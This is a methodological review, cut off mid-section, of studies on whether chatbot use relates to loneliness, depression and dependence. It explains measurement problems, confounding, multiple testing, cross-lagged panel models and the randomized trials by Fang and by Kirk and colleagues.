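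Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat records. European data protection law entitles users to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right to collect 825,000 ChatGPT interactions from 300 people. Donated records avoid errors of memory, but people willing to share their private conversations may be unusual, and a ChatGPT export leaves out conversations with other chatbots, such as Replika. Even complete logs may not show how long people spent using a chatbot. Fang and colleagues estimated minutes of use from the number of messages, so someone who thought about a reply for ten minutes could look the same as someone who glanced at it.

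### When participants guess what the study is about

Researchers can't disguise a chatbot the way they can disguise a drug, and someone paid to give up AI for two weeks can probably guess what the researchers are looking for. Participants may then change their answers or behavior to fit what they think the researchers expect, which is called a demand effect. Researchers can't easily distinguish a demand effect from an effect of the chatbot using a questionnaire.

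Questions about dependence seem especially vulnerable to suggestion. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* describes an experiment with 824 adults who rated their own Instagram use. When researchers encouraged them to see it as addictive, most did so readily, and many called themselves addicted without having real symptoms. Weekly questions about missing a chatbot might have a similar effect. In a trial that asks both groups the same questions, this would distort the comparison only if one group were more suggestible, perhaps because its members used a chatbot that made the idea of being addicted more believable.

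One remedy is to compare chatbots that differ in ways participants don't know about. Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot warmer or colder by altering the model's internal calculations, and each person used only one version. People could tell that their chatbot was friendly, but they had little reason to suspect that others had a cold one, which makes the comparison between versions more trustworthy. When the control group uses no chatbot, researchers can give it a plausible activity, such as keeping a journal, and ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was testing.

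Researchers can also record what people do. Kirk and colleagues, for example, checked whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Researchers can also count calls to friends or sample the sounds of daily life. These measures depend less on people's opinions of themselves, but they still need interpretation. A student may phone friends less often because of exams, and some people say goodbye to a chatbot out of politeness.

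For mood, the best remedy is probably daily sampling, with a phone asking people at random times how they feel and who they are with. Kirk and colleagues recorded mood just before and after conversations, which shows how it changed during a chat but not whether the change lasted. If a woman rates her mood at 50 before a chat, 60 just after it and 49 at bedtime, only the bedtime rating shows that the improvement did not last. Five prompts a day for two weeks would give 70 ratings per person, enough to average out much of the noise. But frequent prompts are tiresome and may lead more people to drop out.

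### Scales that may count heavy use as harm

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Many used questions borrowed from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or computers, and one used seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

One questionnaire in the review included three different kinds of statement. Finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT suggests a loss of control. Agreeing that "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" suggests attachment. Always preferring to use ChatGPT to find information may just mean that it works well, and even feeling uncomfortable without a useful tool, such as glasses, isn't usually treated as a disorder. If researchers add these answers together, a contented heavy user can get the same score as someone who keeps trying and failing to quit.

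When researchers report that heavy use predicts dependence, the argument is circular, because some of the dependence questions measure heavy use. Dagnino and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that linked AI dependence to anxiety about AI, because its dependence questions already covered that anxiety. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chatted for longer scored higher on dependence, problematic use and loneliness. The link with loneliness can't be circular in this way, since the UCLA loneliness questions don't mention chatbots, but lonelier people may have chosen to chat for longer.

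Fang and colleagues adapted their dependence questions from a scale about depending on other people. They measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has 11 questions based on criteria for gaming disorder. After a week, the average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible. Most people's scores could hardly go any lower, so a few people with higher scores could largely determine the averages.

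No official diagnostic manual includes a chatbot disorder. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) identifies at least seven instruments, all at an early stage of validation, and finds the boundary between heavy engagement and problematic use unclear. Vasiliu's own definitions are also hard to reconcile, since dependence is described as more severe than problematic use, yet impairment or distress is required for problematic use but not for dependence.

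Estimates of how common these problems are depend heavily on the instrument. Vasiliu cites rates of 17% among Chinese adolescents and 33% among undergraduates in Zimbabwe, but those figures come from different scales. A scale's cut-off can also determine the rate in advance. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* labels the top quarter of scores "high", so about a quarter of its original sample had to score high even if nobody had a problem. The scale's developers say it isn't meant for diagnosis.

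Kirk and colleagues used a more direct measure, tracking how much people liked their chatbot and how sad they felt when each week's conversations ended. They treated falling liking combined with rising sadness as a sign of developing dependency. One additional person fit this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, but the pattern may be harmless. The main classification used only the direction of the two trends, so a barely noticeable rise in sadness counted the same as a steep one.

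*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Bursa's *Study* (2025) summarizes the paper's conclusion as a lack of solid scientific evidence for a clinical addiction. Its headline, that chatbots are not addictive, goes too far, because weak scales could also fail to detect a real addiction. Dagnino and colleagues sensibly propose that use becomes problematic when it causes real impairment, loss of control or distress. Researchers could ask about lost sleep, missed work and failed attempts to stop, and record the amount of use separately. One existing scale covers both failed attempts to cut down, as described in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, and the urge to use AI "more and more", as quoted in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain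 Mediators*. By Dagnino and colleagues' standard, the failed attempts are better evidence of problematic use than the urge.

### Testing many outcomes at once

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a chatbot has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes and researchers test them all, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Chatbot studies can easily reach 20 tests by measuring loneliness, mood, dependence and socializing, then repeating the tests for men, women, heavy users and anxious users.

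Kirk and colleagues limited this problem by registering their main hypotheses in advance and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th smallest of $m$ with $0.05k/m$. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. If five outcomes give p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first result remains significant, although three were below 0.05.

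The correction for multiple tests depends on which outcomes researchers group together, because smaller groups have more lenient significance thresholds. Kirk and colleagues regrouped their outcomes after registering the study, but found the same pattern when they used the original groups. Fang and colleagues also tested many personal traits and perceptions of the chatbot, and rightly present those results as exploratory.

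### How large an effect has to be to matter

At the start of Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness had an SD of 0.77 on the 1 to 4 scale, so an effect of 0.1 SD is about 0.08 points. If one group is 0.1 SD less lonely than another, and scores in both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the less lonely group will be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The 53% is $\Phi(0.1/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

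The same effect looks bigger at the extremes. If a cut-off marks the loneliest 10% of people and everyone then becomes 0.1 SD lonelier, the share beyond the cut-off rises to about 12%, an increase of nearly a fifth.

| Effect | Points on the loneliness scale | Chance that the person from the better group is less lonely | Share beyond the 10% cut-off after a shift for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
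| 0.05 SD | 0.04 | 51% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 SD | 0.08 | 53% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 SD | 0.15 | 56% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 SD | 0.39 | 64% | 21.7% |

These figures are calculated as if everyone shifts by the same amount. An average shift of 0.1 SD could also come from 5% of people becoming 2 SD lonelier while the rest don't change. If those 5% were a random sample, about 13.3% of all people would end up beyond the cut-off. Researchers should therefore report how many people got much worse as well as the average change.

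Whether one person would notice an effect is a separate question. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, interviewed 400 UK primary care patients four times, two weeks apart, and asked whether they felt better. Patients became more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same once their scores had fallen by about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 or 1.5 on the GAD-7. For those with moderately severe symptoms, a fall of about 20% is a useful guide to a noticeable improvement. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, define the threshold for a noticeable improvement as the change that gives a patient a 50% chance of feeling better, given how severe the symptoms were at the start.

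Clinicians need a larger change in score before they can be confident that one patient's symptoms have changed. *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* uses a threshold of six points on the PHQ-9, because a smaller change could be measurement error. A patient whose score falls from 15 to 12 might well feel better, but a three-point drop alone wouldn't prove it.

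If the SD on the PHQ-9 were five points, an effect of 0.1 SD would be half a point, which few people would notice if everyone changed equally. Many participants in chatbot trials also start with mild symptoms, and Kounali and colleagues conclude that such people are unlikely to notice a benefit that would matter to someone more depressed.

An average shift too small to notice could still matter across a whole population. If a million people each became 0.1 SD lonelier, about 19,000 more of them would pass the 10% cut-off. But this assumes the effect is real, and a small bias could produce an apparent effect of the same size. If six in ten participants in one group ticked one box lower on a single UCLA question to please the researchers, their group's average would fall by 0.075 points, or about 0.1 SD.

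## Does chatbot use lead to distress, or distress to chatbot use?

Adults who use AI every day report slightly more depression, on average, than adults who use it less. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. Participants had signed up to commercial survey panels, so they weren't a random sample of the public, but the researchers set quotas in each state and weighted the answers to match census figures. Participants reported how often they used "artificial intelligence (AI)" by choosing one of seven options, from never to multiple times a day. Just over half had never used it, and 10.3% used it at least daily.

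Daily users averaged 7.4 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and everyone else averaged 6.3. The researchers then adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in an urban, suburban or rural area. After this adjustment, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). These gaps are about 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations (SD 6.7). Anxiety and irritability followed a similar pattern.

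Perlis and colleagues also report that daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more). Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so they differ from risk. Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9% scored 10 or more, which is odds of 0.35. Raising those odds by 29% gives 0.45, which is a risk of about 31%. The adjusted difference is therefore about five people in every hundred.

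Personal use was associated with slightly higher depression scores (0.31 points), while use for work or school was not. Intimate conversations might cause harm, but the result is equally consistent with distressed people having more personal questions to ask. Personal use also presumably included requests that weren't intimate, such as asking for recipes. The abstract describes the association as "particularly among younger users", but in the results it was strongest at ages 45 to 64, weaker at 25 to 44, and not statistically significant at 18 to 24. The youngest group included only 214 daily users, though, so the survey could easily have missed an association there.

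To test whether daily AI users are simply people who spend all day online, the researchers added social media use to their model. The association with AI use stayed the same. But AI use and social media use had a correlation of 0.00, and when two habits are unrelated, adjusting for one hardly changes the result for the other. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that AI might be affecting a different set of people. Another possibility is that the survey measured social media use poorly, since only about a fifth of participants reported using any platform daily, which seems low for American adults in 2025.

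### Surveys of people who use chatbots for company or support

Some surveys cover only people who already use companion chatbots, so they compare heavier users with lighter ones. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and built a model that accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), the size of people's social networks and problematic use did. But if heavy use increases loneliness by leading to problematic use, then problematic use is a mediator, and holding it constant, as this model did, hides that harm.

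The first Character.AI survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, linked confiding in chatbots to low wellbeing. Zhang and Dora Zhao told Stanford HAI that chatbots may fail to recognize emotionally charged conversations or respond to them well. The link could also arise because people with low wellbeing are more likely to confide in chatbots.

Selection is probably strongest in surveys about mental health support. *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a survey in which 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 said they had used a chatbot for this purpose. A comparison with peers who had not would almost certainly find more distress among the users, because distress is the usual reason for seeking support.

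### What adjustment removes

In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily AI users were more often male, young, urban, educated and well paid. About 34% of them had household incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of everyone else, so a comparison that didn't adjust for such differences could make AI use look better for mental health than it is.

Adjustment can't remove the influence of anything the survey didn't record. Suppose AI use raises a person's depression score by $\beta$ points, and some unrecorded trait raises it by $\gamma$ points. The survey will then estimate the effect of AI use as

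$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

where $\delta$ is how much more common the trait is among users than among non-users who match them on everything recorded. Imagine that a history of depression adds six points to someone's current score. If 38% of daily users had such a history, compared with 20% of matching non-users, $\gamma\delta$ would be $6 \times 0.18 = 1.08$. That would account for the whole gap even if $\beta$ were zero. An imbalance of 18 percentage points is large, but several smaller ones could add up to the same total.

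Perlis and colleagues say they could not rule out existing psychiatric diagnoses as one possible explanation. They say their results are equally consistent with AI use increasing depression, depression increasing AI use, and neither affecting the other. Recording more background traits would help with the last possibility, but to check for reverse causation, researchers need to know how people felt beforehand.

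### Measuring the same people again

The same team did this in a second study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), using three rounds of survey data collected from June 2024 to January 2025, before the one-off survey. In a target trial emulation, researchers describe the randomized trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, what they would compare and when follow-up would begin. They then look for people in existing data who fit that description and make the groups as similar as they can at the start, usually by weighting some people more than others.

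Of 19,099 people in the first round, 15% used AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, the change in these frequent users' depression scores was 0.18 points better than the change in other people's (interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse). The standard deviation (SD) in the later survey was 6.7, so this rules out average harm of more than about 0.09 SD. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the team concluded that the earlier associations may have arisen from confounding.

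This is good evidence against a large average harm over a few months, but it has weaknesses that the confidence interval doesn't reflect. Only 16.3% of participants returned for follow-up. If frequent users returned at the same rate as others, fewer than 500 of them did. The researchers also searched for groups that responded differently and found none, but with so few frequent users they could easily have missed a small group that did badly.

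The frequent users had also started using AI before the study began. If a man's depression score rose by three points in his first months with a chatbot and then stayed there, researchers who first measured him after that rise would record no change. A drug trial avoids this problem by starting follow-up at the first dose. The emulated trial is therefore better evidence of whether depression keeps getting worse as people continue to use AI than of what happens when they start.

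### How cross-lagged models work

To test both directions of cause at once, researchers often use a cross-lagged panel model. Suppose they measure loneliness, $L$, and chatbot use, $C$, in January and again in May. They then fit two equations:

$$L_{\text{May}} = aL_{\text{Jan}} + bC_{\text{Jan}} + \text{error}$$

$$C_{\text{May}} = cC_{\text{Jan}} + dL_{\text{Jan}} + \text{error}$$

The numbers $a$ and $c$ measure how much people stayed the same between January and May. The number $b$ measures whether people who used chatbots more in January were lonelier in May than others who had been equally lonely in January. The number $d$ measures the reverse, whether people who were lonelier in January used chatbots more in May than others who had started at the same level of use.

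This is a real improvement on a one-off survey, but the model can find effects in both directions when there are none. Imagine people whose loneliness and chatbot use never affect each other. Some are lonely by temperament, and people of that kind also tend to use chatbots more, so the correlation between the two lasting levels is 0.5. Everyone also has better and worse months at random. If lasting levels account for 60% of the variation in scores at any one time, loneliness in January will correlate at 0.6 with loneliness in May, and at 0.3 with chatbot use in either month. With every score measured in SDs, the model then gives

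$$b = \frac{0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.13$$

and $d$ comes out the same. A researcher would report that loneliness and chatbot use feed each other. The error arises because a single loneliness score is an imperfect guide to what someone is usually like. A habitually lonely man might have an unusually good January. His heavy chatbot use in January is a clue that he is normally lonelier than he looks, so it "predicts" that his loneliness will return by May. Surveying more people would only make the false result more precise.

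A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with this by separating each person's usual level from their ups and downs. It splits the loneliness of person $i$ at time $t$ into three parts:

$$L_{it} = \mu_t + \alpha_i + l_{it}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average for everyone at that time, $\alpha_i$ is how much lonelier than average this person generally is, and $l_{it}$ is how far they are from their own usual level. The model splits chatbot use the same way and estimates cross-lagged effects only among the departures from usual. These effects show whether people who use a chatbot more than they usually do are lonelier than usual at the next survey. Researchers need at least three rounds of data, because with two they can't separate a person's usual level from temporary changes.

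Even this version can mislead, because it removes lasting differences between people but not the influence of events, such as a breakup, that change both chatbot use and loneliness. Its results also depend on the gap between surveys. If an evening with a chatbot affects someone's loneliness for a week, surveys every four months will probably miss the effect. And if years of chatbot use have already made someone lonelier, that harm will be part of the person's usual level, which the model removes.

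### A year of loneliness in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Of these, 979 completed all four and 466 completed three. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months, such as for companionship, regular social conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, and average use didn't change significantly over the year.

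People who reported more emotional isolation in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People whose use had increased also tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. The order of events is fairly clear because each survey covered the previous four months, so the use reported in the second survey came before the isolation reported in the third.

When Folk and Dunn used their broader measure of social connection, only the path from loneliness to chatbot use was significant. The evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness therefore comes from a single question about feeling emotionally isolated.

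Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she wouldn't expect chatbots to reshape people's whole self-image, and that subtler changes should show up first in feelings of isolation. This is reasonable, because a single question is usually noisier than a longer scale, so noise alone would have made the effect harder to find on the isolation question. But the broader measure could detect some changes, since Hedrih reports that people who went through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later. The study might well have detected a drop in connection from chatbot use as large as the one from a breakup, but it could have missed a smaller one.

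Chance could also explain why the result was significant on one measure and not on the other. The two estimates could be quite close, with one just above the significance threshold and one just below, so the difference in significance doesn't show that chatbots affect the two measures differently. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

They also asked about major life events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use, which counts against the idea that a breakup causes both the chatbot use and the loneliness. But people can also become isolated without any such event. Friends might lose touch over several months, or an old depression might gradually return, and either could lead someone first to use a chatbot and then to report feeling worse on the next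 survey.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults twice, about a year apart. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three different characters. The first survey had 1,182 participants, and 439 of them answered the second.

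The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to share personal matters with them. The intensity scale covers time and also, for example, whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Participants rated six statements about their wellbeing from 1 to 7, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", the second of which the researchers scored in reverse.

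People's habits lasted and in some ways deepened. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more than less intensive users who had started with the same levels of companionship use and confiding. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But another 108 people had stopped using chatbots, so counting only those who continued would exaggerate how much people become attached over time.

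Zhang and colleagues examined the association between use and wellbeing with a mediation model, which divides an association into a direct path and an indirect path through a third variable. Here the indirect path ran from use in the first survey, through use in the second, to wellbeing in the second. Its size is the product of its two steps, which for intensity were 0.42 and −0.08, giving about −0.03. The results below are in SDs and adjusted for earlier wellbeing.

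| Measure of use | First-survey use to second-survey use | Second-survey use to second-survey wellbeing | Indirect path | Direct path from first-survey use to second-survey wellbeing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) |
| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |
| Companionship, from multiple-choice answers and ratings | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |
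| Willingness to confide | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) |

None of the direct paths was statistically significant. That doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because a direct path holds later use constant, and early use could do harm by leading to continued use. Adding the direct path and the path through later use gives the overall association, which is about −0.06 SD for intensity. This is small, but it is at least an association between wellbeing and use a year earlier.

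The indirect paths are weaker evidence than the word "longitudinal" suggests, because their second step compares use and wellbeing in the same survey. If some people became unhappy during the year and then turned to Character.AI, the association in that step would be negative even if the chatbot did them no harm. The model adjusts for how people felt a year earlier, but it can't show whether their mood or their use changed first.

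Zhang and colleagues tried to check how much timing mattered by simulating people's use at points between the surveys, blending each person's first and second answers in different proportions. When they reran the models, the association with wellbeing stayed negative throughout but shrank as they gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most, but we would also expect this pattern if unhappiness drives current use. The simulated figures contain no new information about what people did during the year, so they can't show which explanation is right.

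The evidence for the indirect paths also depends on how many tests we correct for. Three of the paths were significant (p = 0.025, 0.037 and 0.048), and the fourth, for companionship ratings, was not (p = 0.103). All three remain significant if we apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them alone, but none does if we include the fourth.

### Did the users see less of other people?

The same study includes the most direct cohort test of social displacement. In the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17 SD for each SD of intensity), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14 SD for each SD of time). Multiplying these gives an indirect path from intensity to wellbeing of about −0.02. The paths for companionship and confiding were about the same size, and all three would easily remain statistically significant after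 the correction for multiple tests.

But Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's time with others fell. Every step of this path compares answers given on the same day. The question covered coworkers and classmates as well as friends, so a man who lost his job would report less time with others. He might also be unhappier and have more free time for Character.AI. In the model, this would look like displacement by the chatbot, even though the job loss caused it.

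The researchers also say that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between use and wellbeing, which overstates their results. For intensity of use, the association with wellbeing in the second survey was −0.08 SD. The path through in-person contact accounts for about −0.02 of that, or less than a third. The remaining −0.06 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show it was zero. Among people who still used chatbots, the remaining association was larger, at −0.11 SD, and significant.

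### Correcting for the people who did not return

Almost two-thirds of the Character.AI participants were missing from the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific and the researchers couldn't contact them. This was true of about 60% of the original group, and more than nine in ten of the others took part. The people who returned had been less intensive users at the start, and had reported lower wellbeing, than those who didn't return. This makes the paper's raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers everyone and the second covers only those who returned.

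Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, a method for estimating what a study would have found if nobody had dropped out. First they estimated each person's chance of returning from their age, gender, wellbeing, chatbot use and other traits, including how many tasks they had completed on Prolific. They then turned that estimate into a number called the inverse Mills ratio:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\phi(z_i)}{\Phi(z_i)}$$

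Here $\Phi(z_i)$ is the person's estimated chance of returning, and $\phi(z_i)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z_i$. The ratio is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance.

If someone was unlikely to return but did, something unrecorded probably brought them back. Perhaps they had become lonely and had more time for surveys. If such hidden reasons also affect wellbeing, wellbeing among those who returned will vary with the ratio. Including the ratio in the model removes that part of the bias, provided the hidden influences follow a bell curve and the model of who returns is right.

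In practice, the method also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. Experience on Prolific was the obvious candidate because it strongly predicted who came back, but people who complete thousands of online tasks may also spend more time at home alone. The ratio made almost no difference to wellbeing, but people with a higher ratio, who had been less likely to return, spent more time with others in person (0.17 SD for each SD of the ratio in the model for confiding). That could be the hidden selection that the method is meant to detect. It could also mean that experienced Prolific users, or people with low wellbeing, see fewer people, in which case the correction might introduce an error.

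### A semester among Chinese students

Students are important to study because many use chatbots daily while they are still making friends. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times during one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had used a chatbot in the three months before the study. The analysis covers 1,200 of the 1,500 students who gave valid answers in the first survey. The surveys measured how supported students felt by chatbots, using statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for", rather than how much they used them.

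Among students who had been equally lonely, those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third (−0.166 SD for each SD of support), though the same association between the first and second surveys was weak and nonsignificant. But students who felt more supported were also more anxious eight weeks later about dealing with people (about 0.16 SD), and more anxious students later became lonelier (0.20 to 0.23 SD). Chatbots might comfort shy students while making it easier for them to avoid the conversations that would make them less shy. Or students who were becoming more anxious might have found chatbots more comforting.

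Support from chatbots was associated with less loneliness later among students who already felt well supported by friends and family (−0.287), but not among those who felt poorly supported (−0.023). This doesn't fit well with the view that chatbots help most when people have nobody else.

Hu also tried a random-intercept version of the model, but it never reached a stable answer. The main results therefore come from the older kind of model, in which lasting differences between people can appear as effects in both directions. Hu recruited whole classes without recording who was in which class. Classmates often resemble each other, so the results are probably less precise than the reported p-values imply.

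Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Average depression scores were nearly the same in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with similar spreads, yet the share of students reported to have reached the cut-off of 10 rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. Every student whose answers were matched across the first two surveys also appears in the third, which would be remarkable given that nobody was paid to take part. Until someone explains these figures, the study deserves much less weight than the surveys by Folk and Dunn.

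### How analysts' choices change small associations

Researchers have had a similar argument about social media for years, and the evidence can support either alarm or calm depending on which findings are emphasized. Perlis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found moderate associations between frequent social media use and depression among adolescents and young adults, and an earlier review that found both benefits and harms. A few studies that followed people over time suggest that use comes before low mood. One meta-analysis found no benefit from giving up social media, while two randomized trials found that a short break helped very slightly.

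Small associations are easy to argue about, partly because the same one can sound large or trivial depending on the statistic used. In the American survey of AI use, daily users had about 30% higher odds of moderate depression, but daily use accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in depression scores.

How a study defines a chatbot user can change its results. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports on 952 people who answered questions about unusual experiences that can precede psychosis, and how distressing they found them. Distress was almost the same in people who had ever used generative AI and people who hadn't (a difference of 0.05 SD), but those who used it several times a day scored 0.54 SD higher than less frequent users. This larger gap doesn't show that AI caused the distress, because people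 with racing or suspicious thoughts may have more reasons to keep using it.

Combining different uses can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, how often students used AI had almost no association with depression (−0.016). Broken down by purpose, searching for information was associated with fewer symptoms (−0.089), and chatting or seeking companionship with slightly more (0.039). Help with writing (0.060) and programming (0.057) had larger associations than companionship did, so these results don't show that intimate use is especially risky. Students who are behind on their essays may be both more depressed and more likely to ask for help, and a similar explanation could apply to companionship.

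The choice of which variables to adjust for can also change the size of an association. In the student cohort, Hu estimated the link between feeling supported by chatbots and later loneliness at −0.091 with minimal adjustment and −0.165 with full adjustment, so the apparent benefit nearly doubled. Adjusting for more variables does not always make an estimate more accurate, particularly when chatbot use might affect some of them, such as depression.

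With three definitions of use, four outcomes, three sets of adjustments, and the option of analyzing everyone or only women, researchers have $3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$ possible analyses, and they could probably defend any of them. If the true association is close to zero, some of the 72 will suggest harm and others benefit. Researchers can avoid picking the result they prefer by choosing one analysis in advance, or by running all 72 and reporting the full range of results, called a specification curve.

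A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't show which analyses are right. For example, it can't show whether time with friends is a confounder, which researchers should hold constant, or a mediator, which they shouldn't. And if none of the 72 analyses accounts for how depressed people were before they started using chatbots, all 72 could give similar but wrong results.

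## What happens when people are assigned to use a chatbot

Researchers who assign chatbot use at random avoid many of the problems of surveys and cohorts, but they have to decide what the comparison group will do. Some have given that group a different chatbot, and others a diary, a word game or a fellow student to write to. These trials have mostly found small average differences or none, but they compared different things, so their similar results don't amount to agreement.

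### Voice, text and the choice of topic

The best-known trial compared different ways of using a chatbot and had no group that went without one. Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 participants to nine conditions for four weeks. A third typed to ChatGPT, a third spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and a third spoke to one with a more expressive voice. Within each of these groups, some people could talk about anything, some were given personal topics, and some were given impersonal ones. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

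In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people assigned a voice chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal topics seemed slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything. The team's October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, socializing, dependence or problematic use.

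The participants and their answers were the same both times, so the difference must come from the analysis, and most likely from how it handled minutes of use. In March, the researchers adjusted for each person's average daily minutes and let the effect of a condition vary with those minutes. For voice against text, a model of this kind looks like

$$L_{\text{end}} = aL_{\text{start}} + b_1V + b_2M + b_3VM + \text{error}$$

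where $L$ is loneliness, $V$ is 1 for voice and 0 for text, and $M$ is minutes a day. The gap between voice and text is then $b_1 + b_3M$, which is a different number for every amount of use. If $M$ counts up from zero, $b_1$ alone is the predicted gap between people who never open the chatbot.

As a hypothetical example, suppose $b_1$ is −0.10 and $b_3$ is 0.02. Voice then looks helpful at one minute a day, makes no difference at five, and looks harmful at ten. Since the average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would show almost no difference. The same data could therefore produce both the March and the October findings.

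### Why minutes of use are the wrong thing to hold constant

A worse problem with the March approach is that the version of the chatbot people are assigned can change how long they use it, so comparing people with equal minutes of use can undo the randomization.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people are assigned to use a chatbot by text and 200 by voice. Each group contains 100 lonely people, and neither version has any effect on loneliness. Lonely people chat more than others, and everyone chats more by voice than by text.

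| Assigned to | Light users | Lonely light users | Heavy users | Lonely heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 140 | 50 (36%) | 60 | 50 (83%) |
| Voice | 60 | 10 (17%) | 140 | 90 (64%) |

Half of each group is lonely, so comparing the whole groups correctly shows no effect. But comparing light users and heavy users separately will show that the share who are lonely is 19 percentage points lower with voice in both cases. Anyone who types to a chatbot for a long time is probably lonely, whereas many people will talk to a pleasant voice for a long time just because they enjoy it. This false benefit of voice is in the same direction as the one reported in March.

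Fang and colleagues also adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which would fix the error in this example if the measure were perfect. But that adjustment can't account for events during the study. If someone's roommate moved out in the second week, that person might chat more and finish lonelier because of the move.

Minutes of use could also be a mediator. An expressive voice might isolate people by keeping them talking longer, and adjusting for minutes would then hide that harm.

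Comparing the groups as assigned avoids all of this. The comparison is also fairly precise in this trial, because there were about 327 people for each way of communicating and starting scores explained most of the variation in final loneliness. By a rough calculation, the interval for voice against text would extend only about 0.07 SD either way. Given the October null result, whether people type or talk for five minutes a day probably matters very little, at least for loneliness.

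### Heavier users did worse, but nobody assigned them to heavy use

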